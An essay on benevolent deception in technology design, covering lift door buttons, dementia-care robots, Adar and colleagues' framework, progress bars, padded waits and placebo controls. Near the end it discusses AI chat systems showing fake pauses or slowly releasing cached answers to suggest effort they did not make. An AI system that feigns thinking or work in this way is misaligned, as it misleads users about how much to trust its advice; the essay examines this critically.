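# Benevolent deception in the design of computers and robots

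## What counts as deception by an interface or a robot

Benevolent deception is deception that designers build into a computer system or robot for the good of the person it misleads. The term seems to come from medicine, according to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, and some doctors still leave out details of a diagnosis when they think bluntness would do harm. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) applied the term to software and machines, and defined it as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". The usual examples include progress bars that make a wait feel shorter, rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, and robot pets that people with dementia take for living animals. Writers disagree about which of these count as deception, largely because they disagree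 about whether deception requires intent.

### The door-close button

Most people who press the door-close button in an American lift see nothing happen, and the popular explanation is that the button is fake. Nick Paumgarten wrote in the New Yorker in 2008 that it "is there mainly to make you think it works" (reproduced in ruk.ca's *New Yorker Blows Lid off Door Close Button*). CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* gave a milder version, in which working buttons disappeared after the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

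Crawford (2023), in *the door close button*, went through the rules and came to a duller conclusion. The button works. Firefighters need it, because in the lift's fire mode the doors no longer close by themselves, and inspectors test that mode regularly. In ordinary service, though, the accessibility rules fix a minimum time T between the signal that a lift has arrived and the moment its doors start to close. The formula is T = D / 1.5, where D is the distance in feet from a point in front of the farthest call button to the middle of the doorway, and 1.5 feet per second is an assumed walking speed. A distance of 16 feet gives nearly eleven seconds. Pressing the button cannot shorten that minimum, as Corada, a firm that advises on the rules, confirms. Installers want fast lifts, so they probably often set the normal waiting time at the legal minimum, which leaves the button no time to save.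 In hospitals, where doors stay open longer to let beds through, Crawford waited out the minimum, pressed, and the doors promptly closed. (Two hospitals is the whole sample.)

Riders know none of this. Their mental model of the lift, or working idea of what it does and how, is that pressing the button makes the doors close sooner. This is wrong for most presses, but experience does not correct it, because the doors close a few seconds later and riders think their press caused it.

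Nobody has lied to the rider in the traditional sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The words "door close" may count as a statement, but they are true.

Deception is broader than lying. In its dictionary sense, it means causing someone to believe something false. People can do this without saying anything, by wearing a police uniform or packing a bag as though for a holiday, or by saying something true that they expect the listener to misread. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception occurs only when someone ends up with a false belief.

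The owner of the building could put up a notice about the button but does not. This is not a lie, because the owner has stated nothing, but it may be deception. Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as deception to let someone go on believing a falsehood or to keep someone from learning a truth. Critics object to the second part because ignorance is different from error. A person can be ignorant of the capital of Estonia without believing that it is Riga. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, Ellin counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it misleads someone into a false conclusion. The silent owner comes close to meeting this definition, because riders don't know the timing rules and are also wrong about what the button does for them. But an owner who has never thought about the matter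 is not deliberately withholding anything.

### The dispute over intention

The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that to deceive someone, a person must intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Carson uses "mislead" for the wider class, which includes causing false beliefs by accident. These conditions are meant to keep the concept of deception from becoming too broad. Without them, a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp would deceive whoever looks at it, and so would a friend who passes on a wrong date in good faith.

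Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, apply the requirement to robots and make it stricter. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) summarises their position as holding that a robot deceives only when its design explicitly misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who write on the ethics of robots, argue that if someone believes a robot has feelings or cares about them, deception has occurred even if nobody intended it. Wang and colleagues credit them with shifting attention from the deceiver to the deceived. The Sharkeys give the example of an edible butterfly that survives because it has the markings of an inedible one, although it doesn't intend to deceive birds. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* also defines robotic deception by the misleading impression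 a robot's signals create, and then divides it into three types according to what the impression is about.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the word "deception". Someone who wants to assign blame needs a definition that requires intention, or at least carelessness. A care-home manager wants to know what the residents believe and what will result from it, whatever the designer intended. It seems clearest to use "deception" to mean causing a false belief, and to say separately in each case whether anyone intended it. This definition doesn't settle whether a deception is right or wrong (the Sharkeys themselves judge a deception by the harm it does).

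### A robot seal and a baby doll

Paro is a furry robot seal for people who need comfort, many of them with dementia. It reacts to touch and voice and learns its name. Tampere University's *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception* describes how a sudden toss of its head startled the writer as an unfamiliar animal would. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve stress, not to pass as a real seal. According to Quartz, care providers say they introduce it factually, though some do so more clearly than others. Sorell and Draper do not count this as deception, because Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe something false. The Sharkeys reply that the illusion of a feeling creature is a deception even without that intent.

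The two sides are also arguing about different beliefs, as shown by a session with Paro that Wang and colleagues include in their review of 26 studies. A staff member told a man named Max that Paro was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Paro then cooed, leaned against him and wagged its flippers, and Max concluded, delighted, that it liked him. He had the facts about what Paro was, but if he meant what he said, he had a false belief about what it felt. That would clearly count as deception by the Sharkeys' standard, but not by Sorell and Draper's.

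People without dementia also talk to machines, and Wang and colleagues warn that such talk does not show that anyone has been fooled. Some people with mild dementia chose to treat the robot seal Paro as a real seal while knowing that it was a robot. This is willing suspension of disbelief, like that of a theatre audience, and the review distinguishes it from deception, which it ties to a lack of awareness. The review suggests that a false belief forms when slower reflection does not revise a quick, automatic impression. In dementia, the balance between the two can shift. One person in the reviewed studies recognised a robot cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others, so whether a machine deceives someone may change from day to day. The studies mostly record words and behaviour, from which beliefs have to be guessed, and the review could not establish which features of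 a robot produce those beliefs.

Doll therapy raises the question of deception without a computer or robot. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to bring back memories of parenthood and give them something to talk about. Some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and a few give up their own beds so that it can sleep. The toymaker did not intend this belief and so has deceived nobody by Carson's definition, but on the Sharkeys' view the residents' false belief is enough to count as deception.

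The broader view is harder to defend when the robot does nothing. *Robot Dilemmas*, a study by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues based on 93 interviews with people working in 13 Swedish nursing homes, describes a woman whose robot cat was, according to staff, permanently switched off. She praised it for being so calm, and kept food and a bowl of water for it. If a motionless toy can deceive, it is hard to see why a cushion could not, and the concept again covers cases like the white object under the coloured lamp. Philosophers who refine the intentional definition require the false belief to rest on evidence that the deceiver has brought about. Keeping that requirement without the intention gives the broader view a usable limit. A purr and a simulated heartbeat are evidence of life, and designers put them there. A belief that persists without them may owe more to the person's illness, although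 fur and a face are also evidence of a sort.

Whether a robot counts as deceptive can depend more on what people say when they hand it over than on the robot itself. In one of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, staff and an experimenter carried in a simple baby-like robot called Hiro, treated it as a human infant, and asked whether the resident would mind looking after "this baby". When it cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Hiro is not far from a doll, but the people presenting it invited the false belief, and that looks like deception on Carson's definition too.

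### Where simplification ends

Simplification in an interface becomes deception only when it leaves the user believing something false that matters to them. Some writers use the word more broadly, for anything an interface leaves out. Pacific Standard calls the computer desktop, with its folders and trash can, "perhaps the most familiar deception of all", because it hides so much code behind a simple front. That stretches the word, because a person who thinks there is a real folder inside the machine is mistaken but can still store and retrieve files just as they expect. A battery reading of 80% when the true figure is 80.4% is just as harmless.

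The trash can icon sometimes deceives users. On many computers, emptying the trash only marks the space as free for reuse, so the files remain recoverable for a while. This makes no difference to someone clearing out old holiday photographs. But someone who empties the trash and then sells the computer, sure that their tax returns are gone, has been misled by the icon about something that matters a good deal to them.

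Medical results are harder to classify, because the same true label can simplify a result for one patient and deceive another. Suppose a clinic's website prints "normal" beside a reading that falls just inside the limit. One patient correctly concludes that nothing needs doing this week. Another wrongly concludes that there is no reason to repeat the test next year, a mistake that may matter very much.

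The condition that the belief must matter is a practical threshold, without which nearly every screen would count as deceptive. The philosophical definitions do not include it, and under them deliberately causing a trivial false belief is still deception. The drawback of the condition is that somebody must judge what matters to the user, usually a designer who has never met them.

### Who does the deceiving

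When a machine misleads someone, the deceiver may be its designers, its owners or operators, or, on some accounts, the machine itself. Sometimes the designers' role is clear, as when researchers cited by Wang and colleagues programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sway slightly while silent so that it would seem to breathe.

In the Swedish nursing homes, the staff did much of the deceiving. Redmalm and colleagues report that care workers in one home gently tossed robot cats into residents' laps so that the cats appeared to be seeking contact. Elsewhere, when a resident's robot dog broke, staff replaced it with an identical one and behaved as if nothing had happened, which kept a false belief alive without an outright lie. An assistant nurse also repeated a colleague's story of a resident who received a robot cat as though it were living, noticed that its ears felt like plastic, and worked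 out the truth. "Why are you trying to trick me?" the resident asked. The complaint was against the staff, and it seems fair, whatever the manufacturer intended.

If deception requires intention, a machine without intentions cannot be the deceiver, and the people behind it are responsible. Danaher's definition, however, allows the robot itself to be the source of the deception. Babel (2026) similarly calls current AI systems' first-person claims to emotions and intentions inherently deceptive, on the grounds that such systems cannot have either. That argument depends on its premise about machine minds, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. The Sharkeys would hold responsible the developers and sellers who should have foreseen the false belief. In the lift example, the legislators, the installer and the owner each acted sensibly, and none of them planned the rider's mistake.

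It is much clearer who is doing the deceiving at a fake bus stop in Düsseldorf. The stop stands outside the Benrath Senior Center and has a bench and an official-looking sign, but no bus ever calls there. Pacific Standard reports that residents with dementia who set off for a home they remember sit down there to wait, and after a while someone invites them back inside. This is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices or beliefs, without consent, for that person's own good. The stop keeps residents safe who might otherwise wander into traffic, but someone else has decided what is good for them. Wang and colleagues find that this is usually the case when carers deceive people with dementia.

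## The case for benevolent deception in interface design

Eytan Adar, a University of Michigan computer scientist, wrote a 2013 paper with Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan, who were then at Microsoft Research. The three argued that designers already deceive users, sometimes to the users' advantage, and that researchers should study how they do it. They presented the paper at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. It cites the Düsseldorf bus stop along with many other designs that mislead people and may do them good. Adar has collected hundreds of such examples, according to Pacific Standard.

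### The rule that good design is honest

The paper starts by disputing "Good design is honest", one of ten principles that the German industrial designer Dieter Rams laid down in the 1970s. Under this principle, a good product "does not attempt to manipulate the consumer with promises that cannot be kept". Designers still buy posters of the ten principles.

Taken literally, that is a rule against overselling. It is less clear how it applies to a rehabilitation robot that under-reports a patient's effort, since under-reporting doesn't exaggerate what the robot can do. But people quote the four-word version, which seems to forbid all deception.

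Adar and colleagues accept that deception often deserves its bad reputation, but they complain that the stigma led researchers to work only on eliminating malicious deception, such as advertisements that trick people into clicking when they are trying to close them. Designers who faced harder cases got little help. Adar told Pacific Standard that "it's not clear that designers have a good grasp" of such decisions.

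Researchers had not entirely neglected the subject. The paper's references include a 1993 article on what interface designers could learn from stage magic, including its ethics, and Adar said in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me* that much of the literature talks about magic and theatre. Adar and colleagues added to this work by calling these things deception and asking when they help. Their complaint of neglect still partly holds. Narwane (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, describes a field that has spent the past decade on dark patterns, the interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

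The boldest part of the case comes from a 2004 paper by Gilbert Cockton, which Adar and colleagues quote: "Traditional disciplines have delivered truth. The goal of HCI is to deliver value." This is persuasive in cases like a tedious wait, where people may care more about how the wait feels than exactly how long it lasts. It is much less persuasive for a fuel gauge or a bank statement, whose value depends almost entirely on accuracy.

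### Motive, means and opportunity

The paper borrows a model from criminology to explain why and how designers deceive. In this model, an investigator asks whether a suspect had a motive, the means and an opportunity.

Designers often use benevolent deception when a system can't do what users expect. People expect every telephone call to reach the right number, but switches fail. A designer can improve the switch, which may be expensive or impossible, or lower people's expectations with an error message. The remaining option is to deceive users by making the system appear to meet their expectations.

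Designers sometimes use deception to change how users behave. Some speech-recognition software works best on ordinary speech, but many people talk to machines in a halting, robotic way. Pacific Standard reports that designers therefore make the software sound more human than is strictly honest, so that people relax and speak normally. Users may overestimate the software as a result, but it recognizes their speech more accurately.

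The deception can take any form that produces a false belief. *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception* (Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2013 paper as documenting the manipulation of users' mental models in ways that benefit both designers and users. The speech software, for example, misleads users through its voice without ever claiming to be a person.

Opportunity is whatever allows the false belief to form and survive, mostly users' ignorance of how the technology works. Adar told Vice that people no longer understand much of the technology they use. Ambiguity also helps, because a user who can think of an innocent explanation for a fault is unlikely to look for another.

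An obvious limit of the model is that it fits fraud equally well. Someone who sends forged bank emails has a motive (money), the means (a copied logo) and an opportunity (customers who can't tell the difference). A designer can use the model to see where deception will be tempting and where it is likely to work, but whether the deception is benevolent depends on who is supposed to gain.

### The telephone switch

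Adar became interested in benevolent deception as an undergraduate in the 1990s, when he learned that the first electronic telephone switches, in the 1960s, occasionally misdirected calls. The engineers could have cut the caller off or played an error message, but they decided it was less obtrusive to let the switch connect the call to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, apologised to a stranger, hung up and tried again, which preserved what the paper calls "the illusion of an infallible phone system".

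The engineers' motive was to hide the gap between a phone service that people took to be reliable and hardware that was not quite reliable. Their means was to connect failed calls to strangers, and they had the opportunity because people really do misdial. Callers could not tell the company's errors from their own, and Gizmodo's *In the ’60s, your “wrong number” was likely the phone company’s error* points out that nobody can now know how many wrong numbers were the company's fault.

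The benefit to the caller is less clear. Redialling is a quick, familiar remedy, and an error message might have been more annoying or confusing. But a short recording asking callers to try again would also have led them to redial, without leaving them to blame themselves for the company's mistake. AT&T, which controlled the American telephone system, clearly benefited because it kept its reputation.

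The deception also affected the stranger who had to get up and answer the telephone. This person was neither the developer nor the user whom the deception was supposed to help, and an error message would not have disturbed them. A definition that mentions only users and developers can easily miss this kind of inconvenience.

### The Netflix fallback

Netflix recommends films and television shows to each subscriber based on what that person seems to like. In December 2010 it explained what happens when the recommendation system fails: "We'll show popular titles instead of personalized picks." Engineers call this graceful degradation, meaning that when one part breaks, the service gets somewhat worse but does not stop. No component works all the time, as Netflix (2011) explained in a later post, so the service has to keep running when parts of it fail.

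The motive here is that subscribers expect personal suggestions the server can't supply. The means is to show popular films instead. The opportunity is unusually good because subscribers don't know what their recommendations should have been, and popular films are plausible guesses for almost anyone. A subscriber who sees a hit that doesn't interest them will probably conclude that the system has guessed badly, as it sometimes does when it is working.

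The fallback is deceptive if the screen labels it "chosen for you", but not if the label is "popular now". Netflix's 2010 post does not mention labels and presents the fallback purely as a matter of reliability. Programmers read it that way too, and Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* picked out the passage as the most essential advice in the post. Netflix may therefore not have intended to mislead anyone, and a subscriber who does form a false belief loses little by it.

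The fallback is good for subscribers, who get something to watch instead of an error page. But they would get the same films under an honest label, so the false belief adds very little to the benefit. With the rehabilitation robot, the benefit depends on the false belief, because the patient tries harder only if they believe the low reading. The case for deception is stronger there than in either of these examples, where the designer could have told the truth and kept most of the benefit.

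### A definition that lets the developer gain

The paper defines benevolent deception as deception intended to benefit both the user and the developer. A deception meant to help therefore qualifies even if it does harm, while one that helps only by accident does not. On Crawford's account, the door-close button doesn't qualify because nobody planned for elevator riders to be misled.

It is realistic for the definition to let the developer benefit, since companies rarely build things without expecting a return, and requiring pure altruism would exclude nearly every commercial product. The problem is that the definition sets no minimum benefit for the user. Nodder, a user researcher who wrote a book on manipulative design, argues that the benefit to the user or to society should be at least as great as the benefit to the designer.

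Pacific Standard describes Adar as looking for a clear line between benevolent deception, which benefits the user, and malevolent deception, which benefits the system's owner to the user's detriment. Some cases fit neither category. The telephone switch, for example, mainly served the company, but each caller lost only a few seconds and suffered only a little embarrassment. Adar and colleagues arranged their examples along a spectrum, which suits such cases better than a clear line.

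Vice raises a harder case, in which a bank tells customers they have less money than they do so that they will save more. The customers may end up with larger savings, and the bank holds larger deposits, so the case fits the definition of benevolent deception exactly. Yet most customers would be furious to find out, and someone who believed the false balance might put off a visit to the dentist or take out a loan they didn't need. The definition describes a kind of deception worth studying, but meeting it doesn't make a deception acceptable.

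### What designers are left to decide

Adar and colleagues say their framework gives designers "a set of tools and principles" and opens new areas of research. Its main practical use is probably to make designers state what they are doing. A team that has to name its motive may notice that it is hiding a fault it could fix. To examine its opportunity, the team must also consider what users don't know and how they might find out. The definition and the model do not specify how much a user must gain or who should judge what counts as a gain.

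Adar later gave Vice a partial answer. The writer Casey Johnston, who is often late, wanted Google Maps to tell her to leave home earlier than its estimates required, because those estimates assumed that everything would go well on New York's subway. Adar thought this was probably acceptable if she had decided she wanted to be punctual, but ethically questionable if the company had decided for her that "this is the kind of person you should be". A person who asks for the lie knows about it, but Adar suggested that she might choose to pretend it was true, much as some people set their watches five minutes fast.

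He also said that honesty and transparency are generally the best option in technology. This position is more cautious than the paper's title might suggest. It treats deception as an exception that needs a reason, which is fairly close to Rams's view.

### Later versions of the idea

Robotics researchers have a similar concept. Shim and Arkin (2016) call benevolent deception by robots "other-oriented", which emphasizes the person deceived and leaves out the developer.

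Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, apply the idea to the external displays that tell other road users what a self-driving car intends to do. They define benevolent deception as misleading statements meant to benefit both parties, and use game theory to work out whether and when the car should disclose its intention, and what it should disclose. When the car aimed to make the encounter as safe as possible, deception improved safety in 40 of 484 cases, or 8.3%. This result is theoretical and counts only deceptions that succeed. The study also found that using the display made the encounter less efficient when participants had little trust in it. A display known for misleading people could therefore become much less useful in the other 444 cases.

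Adar and colleagues had written about systems that deceive their users, but Van Kleek and colleagues considered software that helps users deceive other people, or deceives other systems for them. They invented five tools and described them to 15 people in interviews. One, lieCal, fills a calendar with fictitious appointments and can enlist friends to back them up. Another, lieMoves, gives a phone's apps a false location.

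Participants were much readier to lie to companies than to friends. Eleven objected to deliberately deceiving friends, but many felt that lying to a platform was not really dishonest. A former schoolteacher wanted lieMoves at once: "I wouldn't be lying to anyone, I would be lying to Google." Others worried about being caught. One pointed out that invented meetings would not match the hours logged against a project, which could cost an employee their job. Another disliked lieCal because the calendar would remind him of every lie he had told.

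The participants were a small group recruited through social media and personal contacts, and they were reacting to imaginary tools, so their responses are better evidence of how people justify lying than of what they would do. Most of the lies also fall outside benevolent deception because they don't benefit the party being deceived. A platform gains nothing from receiving a false location, for example. A polite excuse is closer, since inventing a prior engagement can spare the feelings of a friend one finds tiring.

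Van Kleek and colleagues also warn that people who give platforms false data may be free-riding on the honest majority, and that if many did so, everyone would have less reason to trust the data. They suggest that calling tools for giving false data "privacy-enhancing" might make them more acceptable, since participants had more qualms when they thought of what they were doing as lying. They advise platforms to ask for less information, and only for what the service needs, so that users have less reason to lie.

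## Progress bars, simplified displays and buttons that do nothing

Many of the designs Adar and colleagues had in mind are small, everyday things such as progress bars, lift buttons and thermostats. Researchers have tested several in controlled experiments, most of which measured how people felt. Some of the best-known effects shrank when other researchers re-examined them.

### Progress bars

A progress bar normally fills in proportion to the work completed, but it may also speed up, slow down or stall because software can only estimate how long disks and networks will take. In *Rethinking the Progress Bar* (2007), Harrison, Amento and colleagues tested which of these irregularities make a wait feel shorter. They created bars with nine speed profiles, one of them steady, and showed them in pairs to 22 people from two computer research laboratories. Every bar took exactly 5.5 seconds. After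 each pair, participants chose the bar that felt faster or called the two equal.

People preferred bars that accelerated towards the end. The most sharply accelerating bar beat the steady one by a net 13 votes out of 22. Pauses, especially late ones, made a bar feel slower. Harrison and colleagues attribute this to the way people remember experiences, which depends heavily on the most striking moments and the ending, and very little on the length. The experiment recorded only which bar felt faster, not by how much. Participants also tended to choose whichever bar they saw first, which suggests the differences were often slight.

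In the favourite profile, the bar shows (x + 0.5(1 − x))⁸, where x is the fraction of the wait that has passed. Halfway through the wait, the bar is about 10% full (0.75⁸). With a tenth of the wait left it is still only 66% full, so the last third of the bar fills in the last tenth of the wait.

In *Faster Progress Bars*, Harrison, Yeo and Hudson (2010) added moving stripes to the bar. Stripes that drifted backwards while slowing down made the wait seem shortest. *Studies breakdown and topic preparation* (2018), a summary by students who planned to replicate the work, describes the experiment. Twenty people compared seven kinds of striping, and 16 took part in the final test, in which the experimenters adjusted the striped bar's duration each round until it seemed to last as long as the bar beside it. The stripes cut perceived duration by 11%, or about half a second on a five-second wait.

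Wang, Kang and Rau (2022), in *The Magic of Slow-to-Fast and Constant*, used a similar matching method on speed profiles and did not find the advantage that the 2007 study reported. Twenty students compared a steady bar with five-second bars that changed speed, 40 times for each of four profiles. None of the four felt shorter than the steady bar. The bar that slowed down felt as long as a steady bar of 5.67 seconds. The one that sped up matched a steady bar of 5.10 seconds, a difference from five seconds too small for the experiment to detect. The printed formulas for these two bars are swapped, probably by misprint, but if the experimenters also swapped the labels, the result would reverse. Wang, Kang and Rau also cite research in which people were more patient with bars that started fast and then slowed down. A designer who wants people to keep waiting may therefore need the opposite profile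 from one who wants the wait to end pleasantly.

Countdowns can have a similar effect. *Countdown Timer Speed* (2020) describes an experiment with 421 people in which those who saw a faster countdown during a 15-second delay were more satisfied and made more rational decisions in the task that followed. The countdown apparently gave them no information about that task, so their decisions probably improved because of their mood.

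The striped bar hardly counts as deception, because when it is half full, half the work is done, as the user supposes. The user may misjudge the wait by half a second, as the designers intended, but few people would call a decorator deceptive for using a pale ceiling to make a room look higher.

The accelerating bar is harder to excuse. If it shows 10% when a computer has copied half of a file, it is wrong. Harrison and colleagues advise against altering the bar for such jobs, since an ordinary bar can show their progress accurately. They recommend the accelerating bar for jobs like defragmenting a hard drive (gathering up the scattered pieces of files), where the software can only roughly estimate how much work remains. A reading of 10% is less clearly false in those cases, because there may be no definite quantity for the bar to show.

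Users will still draw conclusions from the bar. Suppose a ten-minute installation used the favourite profile. After five minutes the bar would show 10%, and a user who did the arithmetic would expect another 45 minutes and might go out for lunch. The experiments cannot detect this problem, because their waits of 5.5 seconds were too short for anyone to make plans.

The 2007 paper also describes an honest way to get the same pleasant ending. An installer can run its slowest and least predictable stages first, such as fetching updates over an unreliable network, so that the work itself speeds up towards the end and the bar accurately shows it.

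Harrison defends designing how long a wait feels on the ground that "our perception is our reality", and adds that the benefit is essentially free because nobody has to build a faster computer. This seems right for someone at a cash machine who can only stand and watch, but it is a poor argument for someone who has a train to catch and needs the wait to be shorter.

### Padded waits

A company can also gain from making customers wait longer, if they can see something happening in the meantime. For *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built imitation travel and dating websites. In the first of their five experiments, 266 people searched for the same flights. Some got results at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Of those who waited, some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites that the service was supposedly searching, with fares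 appearing as it "found" them. Everyone got the same search results. People who saw the list rated the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

In the second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site displayed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it displayed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%, respectively.

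Buell and Norton call this the "labor illusion". They argue that customers who watch a search conclude that the company is working hard for them, feel grateful, and value the service more in return. Their third experiment, with 143 people, supports this sequence. It also suggests that the amount of work matters less than seeing it done. Participants who read a long list of sites in advance and then waited with only a progress bar believed that the service had searched about 53 sites, whereas those who watched the search guessed 28. Yet the first group rated the service lower (4.49 against 5.13).

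*Worth the Wait* (2026), a study of response times in AI chat, summarises these experiments as showing that the display produced the effect, however much work was actually done. The evidence that the amount of work made no difference is weaker than this summary suggests. In Buell and Norton's fourth experiment, the site searched either 3 or 36 other sites. Showing the work raised the rating by about 0.7 points when there were 36 sites but only about 0.2 when there were 3, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant either, but with 116 participants the experiment could have missed a real difference.

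The effect also has a limit, as visible effort seems to make people rate a service lower when the result is bad. In the fifth experiment, 280 people used a dating site that found them a "perfect match" whose photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. Those who got an unattractive photograph after watching a 15-second search rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for those who got one immediately.

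A real travel site that needs 20 seconds to query the airlines, and shows the search as it happens, deceives nobody. The display becomes deceptive when the search has already finished or never took place, as on the imitation sites. Customers then wait for work that nobody is doing and feel grateful for it. If the company uses their gratitude to charge more, the practice starts to become exploitation.

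The added delay may not be necessary. In the third experiment, people who saw a list of about 100 sites and then got their results immediately rated the service at 4.97, close to the 5.13 from people who watched a 30-second search. The list did not reliably raise ratings above those for an instant result without it (4.76), but users did not have to wait 30 seconds. A real company could show such a list truthfully.

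The evidence for two other well-known padded waits is weaker. Pacific Standard mentions digital signs at amusement parks that overestimate the queue, but it names no park and gives no measurements. A visitor who expects to wait 40 minutes and boards after 30 presumably feels lucky, but another may read the same sign and leave for a ride they like less. The magazine also reports a rumour that Coinstar machines, which count loose change in shops, take longer than they need to because customers distrusted a quick tally. The labor illusion makes the rumour plausible but doesn't show that anyone slowed the machines down.

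Chat systems built on large language models have revived the subject, since people often watch the answers arrive. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same model answered after delays of up to 20 seconds. Trust stayed high at every delay. Modest pauses could make the answers seem better, but long ones risked making them seem worse. One participant who had waited 20 seconds for advice wrote that "the response time made me question if my internet cut off".

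The people interviewed for *Watching AI Think* (2026) used chatbots that displayed their "thinking" before they replied. Many took the thinking time as a sign of effort. Users of a chatbot meant to give emotional support felt that it was pausing to think about them and understand their needs. Users of a more expert-sounding one said they trusted its suggestions more and were more willing to accept them. If an operator added such a pause for effect, it would create a false impression of effort, and that impression would influence whether people followed the advice.

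*Worth the Wait* points to a practical version of the problem. An operator can save money by caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it when someone asks the same thing. A stored answer could appear all at once, but users would then see no display of work, so the operator has a reason to release the text slowly, as though the model were still composing it. However, the study's estimate agrees with Buell and Norton's results that longer waits add no value once people see the same work. It remains unclear how a pause before the first word combines with slowly released text, and finding out would require an experiment that varied the two separately.

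### Placebo controls

A placebo control is a button or setting that has no effect, or less effect than it appears to have. The door-close button in a lift, for example, works only after the legal minimum time has passed. Pacific Standard states that many pedestrian crossing buttons also do not work as advertised, but it gives no count or locations. Given what Crawford found about lifts, a crossing button that seems to do nothing may still work at other times of day.

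The evidence for dummy thermostats is somewhat better. *Built to lie* (Monahan, 2016) quotes a 2003 Wall Street Journal article in which heating and air-conditioning experts acknowledged that many office thermostats are completely fake. Some engineers added a pneumatic device that hisses when someone turns the dial. The experts' testimony is good evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't reliably show how common it is.

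The usual explanation is that such controls please people by giving them a sense of control, which makes discomfort or delay easier to bear. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on social media with an interview study and an online study. Participants browsed a feed of posts, sometimes with a setting that was supposed to adjust what they saw. They were more satisfied when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the setting behaved randomly.

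Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) report in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that a slider labelled "popularity", which actually shuffled the feed, had a large effect, raising satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Vaccaro and Sandvig, who had worked on the earlier research, co-wrote this follow-up study of why the slider worked.

In one experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a slider that only shuffled them. Others had a button that swapped the first two threads, to test whether people simply enjoy clicking things. The largest average difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no setting. Further experiments with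 regular Twitter users also found only small effects.

The average was small partly because only 28% of the people who had the fake slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control, and people who felt in control were more satisfied. Neither the swap button nor a shuffled feed without a slider made people noticeably happier. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the slider most likely raised satisfaction because people expected it to improve the feed, and so judged the feed more kindly after using it.

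They also suggest that the slider in the 2018 study may not have been a true placebo. That study showed ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones. People with no slider were stuck with the same ten. The slider only shuffled the posts, so it didn't help people find popular ones, but it did give them more to read. In the 2025 study everyone could keep scrolling, and most of the slider's advantage disappeared.

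Hsu and colleagues think such controls are rarely ethical on social media, where people have different aims and some are looking for news. They imagine a few exceptions, such as a platform that ignores requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder. They defend this on the grounds that the user would endorse the plan, which is a much stronger condition than enjoying the slider.

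### Displays that lean one way

A rounded battery reading may be slightly too high or too low, but a biased display is wrong in the same direction every time. Its errors do not cancel out, so a user who relies on it will keep making the same kind of mistake.

Casey Johnston wanted Google Maps to pad its estimated arrival times, which hardly ever come true, according to Vice. If the app gives 40 minutes for a journey that usually takes 50, someone who sets off 40 minutes before a job interview will usually be ten minutes late. The underestimate need not be deliberate and doesn't benefit the traveller, so it is not benevolent deception.

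A benevolent designer might secretly add the missing ten minutes. This would help the candidate, but an experienced traveller who already allows ten minutes for delays would unknowingly allow twenty. Someone meeting a friend for coffee might prefer to risk being late. A range, such as 40 to 55 minutes, would let each of them decide how much time to allow, though it would make the screen slightly more cluttered.

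Monahan reports that hotels can calibrate some room thermostats to display an incorrect temperature, and that many allow only a narrow range of adjustment. A guest who feels cold when the thermostat reads 21 degrees has reason to think "It must just be me", and may put on a jumper or wonder whether they are getting ill instead of ringing reception. Monahan argues that this self-doubt helps the hotel by preventing complaints. The callers who apologised for the telephone company's wrong numbers blamed themselves in a similar way.

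Online games often display latency, the delay between a player's action and the server's response. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment in which players enjoyed a game more when the screen showed a lower latency, regardless of the real delay. A falsely low figure does little harm in casual play, but a player who uses it to judge whether their connection is good enough for a tournament may spend weeks practising their aim when the problem is their router.

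### Comfort and decisions

Most of these devices comfort users when they have little to decide. The lift will leave whether or not the rider presses the button, and someone watching a five-second progress bar will probably wait for it to finish. Even in the countdown experiment, where people later made better decisions, the display did not show them what to choose.

People use a few of these devices to make choices, and in those cases a false reading affects their decisions as well as soothing them. Around 2014 the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores. Hsu and colleagues report that people who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as those who saw a low one. Some may have enjoyed the conversations, but they had chosen whom to write to based on a number the company had made up.

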